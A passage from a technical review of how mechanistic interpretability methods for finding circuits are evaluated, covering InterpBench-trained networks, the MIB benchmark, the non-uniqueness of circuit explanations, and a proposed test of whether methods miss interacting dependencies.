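- **Interchange.** The experimenters replace an assigned component's activation with its value on another input and make the same swap in the program. The network pays a penalty if the two outputs differ.
- **Strictness.** They swap the activation of a spare component, and the network pays a penalty if its output changes.

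Without the strictness penalty, spare components often affected the output. With the penalty, the networks passed every swap test on held-out inputs, and their weights were distributed similarly to those of normally trained transformers. Setting spare components to their average also had no effect on the output, but setting them to zero changed it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

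The strictness penalty can miss redundant components because it applies to one spare component at a time. If two spare heads both carry a signal and either is enough, swapping only one of them changes nothing, so the network can avoid the penalty while containing a backup that its official circuit omits.

The training also can't create interactions in the network's final answers that are absent from the program's. Measuring an interaction takes four runs, each either an ordinary run or a swap, and the network has learned to give the program's answer in all of them. Its scores for the possible answers could still interact, even when its final answers don't.

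Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the networks and scored them by ROC-AUC over connections. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, a learned-mask method. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

EAP's poor result may be partly an artefact of these networks' very small gradients, since EAP relies on a single gradient. The gradients may be this small because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they passed every test. That possibility weakens their argument that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large language models.

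### Hand-built gates and hand-worked circuits

To study one kind of dependency, it is easier to build it directly. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For components with values of 0 or 1, one or two such neurons are enough for each of these gates:

A AND B = ReLU(A + B − 1)

A OR B = A + B − ReLU(A + B − 1)

A XOR B = A + B − 2 ReLU(A + B − 1)

majority of A, B and C = ReLU(A + B + C − 1) − ReLU(A + B + C − 2)

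A method's score is the number of inputs it finds. The test on the tiny transformer, where EAP found neither input of an OR gate, was of this kind. Such a test shows exactly when a method fails, but not how often real models contain the kind of gate it fails on.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider the IOI circuit the closest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model, partly because the researchers who found it knocked out whole groups of heads. A method is scored by how many of the circuit's 26 heads it finds. Noising, for example, ranked 19 of them in its top 26. But head 11.6 appears to be a backup that the original list omits, so a method that correctly finds it would lose precision.

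### The MIB benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on the same models, prompts and counterfactuals. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC test. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The team also trained a small transformer, in the style of InterpBench, to follow a known IOI circuit.

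The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks connections or components, and the benchmark calculates two areas from the curve of faithfulness, f, against the share k of the network in the circuit:

CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Circuits that matched the model at every size would give a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, and overshooting raises both. Neither score measures misses, since nobody knows the true circuits of the four language models. Only the trained IOI transformer has a known answer. The table compares the two kinds of score:

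| Method | ROC-AUC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of single connections | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| UGS (a learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked the known connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer prompts because it is slow, and testing connections separately may not predict what happens when many change together. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because EAP also scores connections separately and did much better. The evidence is also weak because it comes from one small network, where even a random ranking scored 0.44 instead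 of the expected 0.5. Across the real models, EAP-IG with a moving input did best on average.

In the other track, a contestant proposes where a model stores a variable and supplies a map, such as a rotation, that separates the variable from everything else. The benchmark then swaps the variable between two inputs and checks the model's answer, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while 30 + 47 has a carry of zero. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the zero from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32.

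DAS did best overall, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. For the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions, DAS scored 77% in Llama, averaged over layers, compared with 66% for neurons and 58% for autoencoder features. For the carry in addition, DAS scored only 54% in Llama and 31% in Gemma. Because the mechanism these models use to add isn't known, the benchmark can't show whether DAS missed the carry variable or the models don't add by carrying.

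*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB in which no circuit method led on both CPR and CMD. Averaging four methods' scores gave the strongest CPR results, including 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another entry favoured connections whose effects had the same sign across random resamples of the training data. It did especially well on CMD, with 0.01 for IOI in Qwen, but its 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama was worse than the 0.09 EAP had scored.

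In the variable track, two versions of DAS with nonlinear functions beat the original on most variables. For the country a city belongs to, the average score in Llama rose from 58% to 70%. For the carry, the one version tested scored 53%, about the same as the original. Arad and colleagues call for more checks, because a flexible nonlinear map can find variables that the model doesn't use.

None of the new circuit entries has a score on the known IOI circuit, so these results don't show whether the new methods miss less than older ones. Matryoshka Attribution's later average of 5.6 doesn't show this either.

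### When several explanations pass

A known mechanism is a fair standard only if the tests can distinguish it from competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this by using two kinds of search to list the possible explanations of a very small network they had trained to compute XOR. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

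The first search began with circuits. It ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations. There were an average of about 536 ways to label each circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A neuron can be labeled either OR or AND, depending on which activations count as "true". For example, if a neuron computes A + B for binary inputs A and B, its activations on the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron is an OR if everything above 0 counts as true, and an AND if only 2 does.

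The second search started with two algorithms for computing XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps, so that swapping their activations always had the effect expected from the algorithm. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not measurably reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from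 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

The circuit counts probably overstate the disagreement. A subnetwork counted as a circuit if it gave the right answers, so adding a neuron that didn't change those answers could produce another circuit. The 159 matches are stronger evidence, because each passed a test based on interventions.

Preferring the smallest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They see more promise in a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network, with a causal justification for anything left out. Requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test would also help.

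Large language models may not have this problem, because they learn many tasks at once. Networks with several gates had fewer explanations, which gives this idea some support. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear with size.

Alternatively, we can stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help to control it. Physicists already accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions.

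A benchmark can penalize a method for returning a valid explanation that differs from the one its designers had in mind. Patching effects avoid this ambiguity. Once a researcher has fixed the components, prompts, replacement values and measure, every set of components has exactly one joint effect, so every interaction has exactly one value. A test of whether methods miss dependencies should therefore score them against measured interactions.

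### A fair test of missed dependencies

Such a test would use networks with planted dependencies of order one, two and three, with and without redundancy, and measure how many of each a method detects. The next table lists seven suitable gates. Each input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The second column gives the highest order of non-zero interaction, which is the same for noising and denoising. The last three columns show whether patching without measurement error would reveal the inputs.

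| Gate | Highest order | Redundant? | Noising singly | Denoising singly | Noising in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and B each add half of the same signal | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A AND B | 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A OR B | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A AND B AND C | 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A OR B OR C | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of A, B and C | 3 | Partly | No | No | Yes |

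A majority vote of five would be harder still, since patching any one or two inputs has no effect in either direction. An XOR with randomly paired prompts is also worth including, because the effects of patching a single input then cancel on average.

The test could work as follows:

1. Assign each gate's inputs to random components of small transformers, along with spare components and others whose effects simply add.
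2. Train the networks with the three InterpBench penalties, but swap groups of components as well as single ones, so that spare components can't back each other up.
3. Scale the gates so that patching all the inputs has the same effect in each. Otherwise a method might miss third-order dependencies only because they are weaker.
4. Patch every subset of each gate's inputs, and discard any network whose measured interactions differ from the design.
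5. Add networks with no planted interactions and count false alarms, because a method that flags every group would never miss one.
6. Give each method the same prompts and the same number of runs, and choose its settings on a separate set of networks.
7. Record whether the method returns all of a gate's inputs and, separately, whether it shows that they interact.
8. Report both detection rates for every gate. With 100 networks per gate, the 95% margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points.

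A method's average score over all the gates would depend on how many of each type the designers included. If nine in ten planted dependencies were additive, a method that missed every interaction could still score 90%. Nobody knows how common each type is in language models, so the designers can't choose a mix that matches them.
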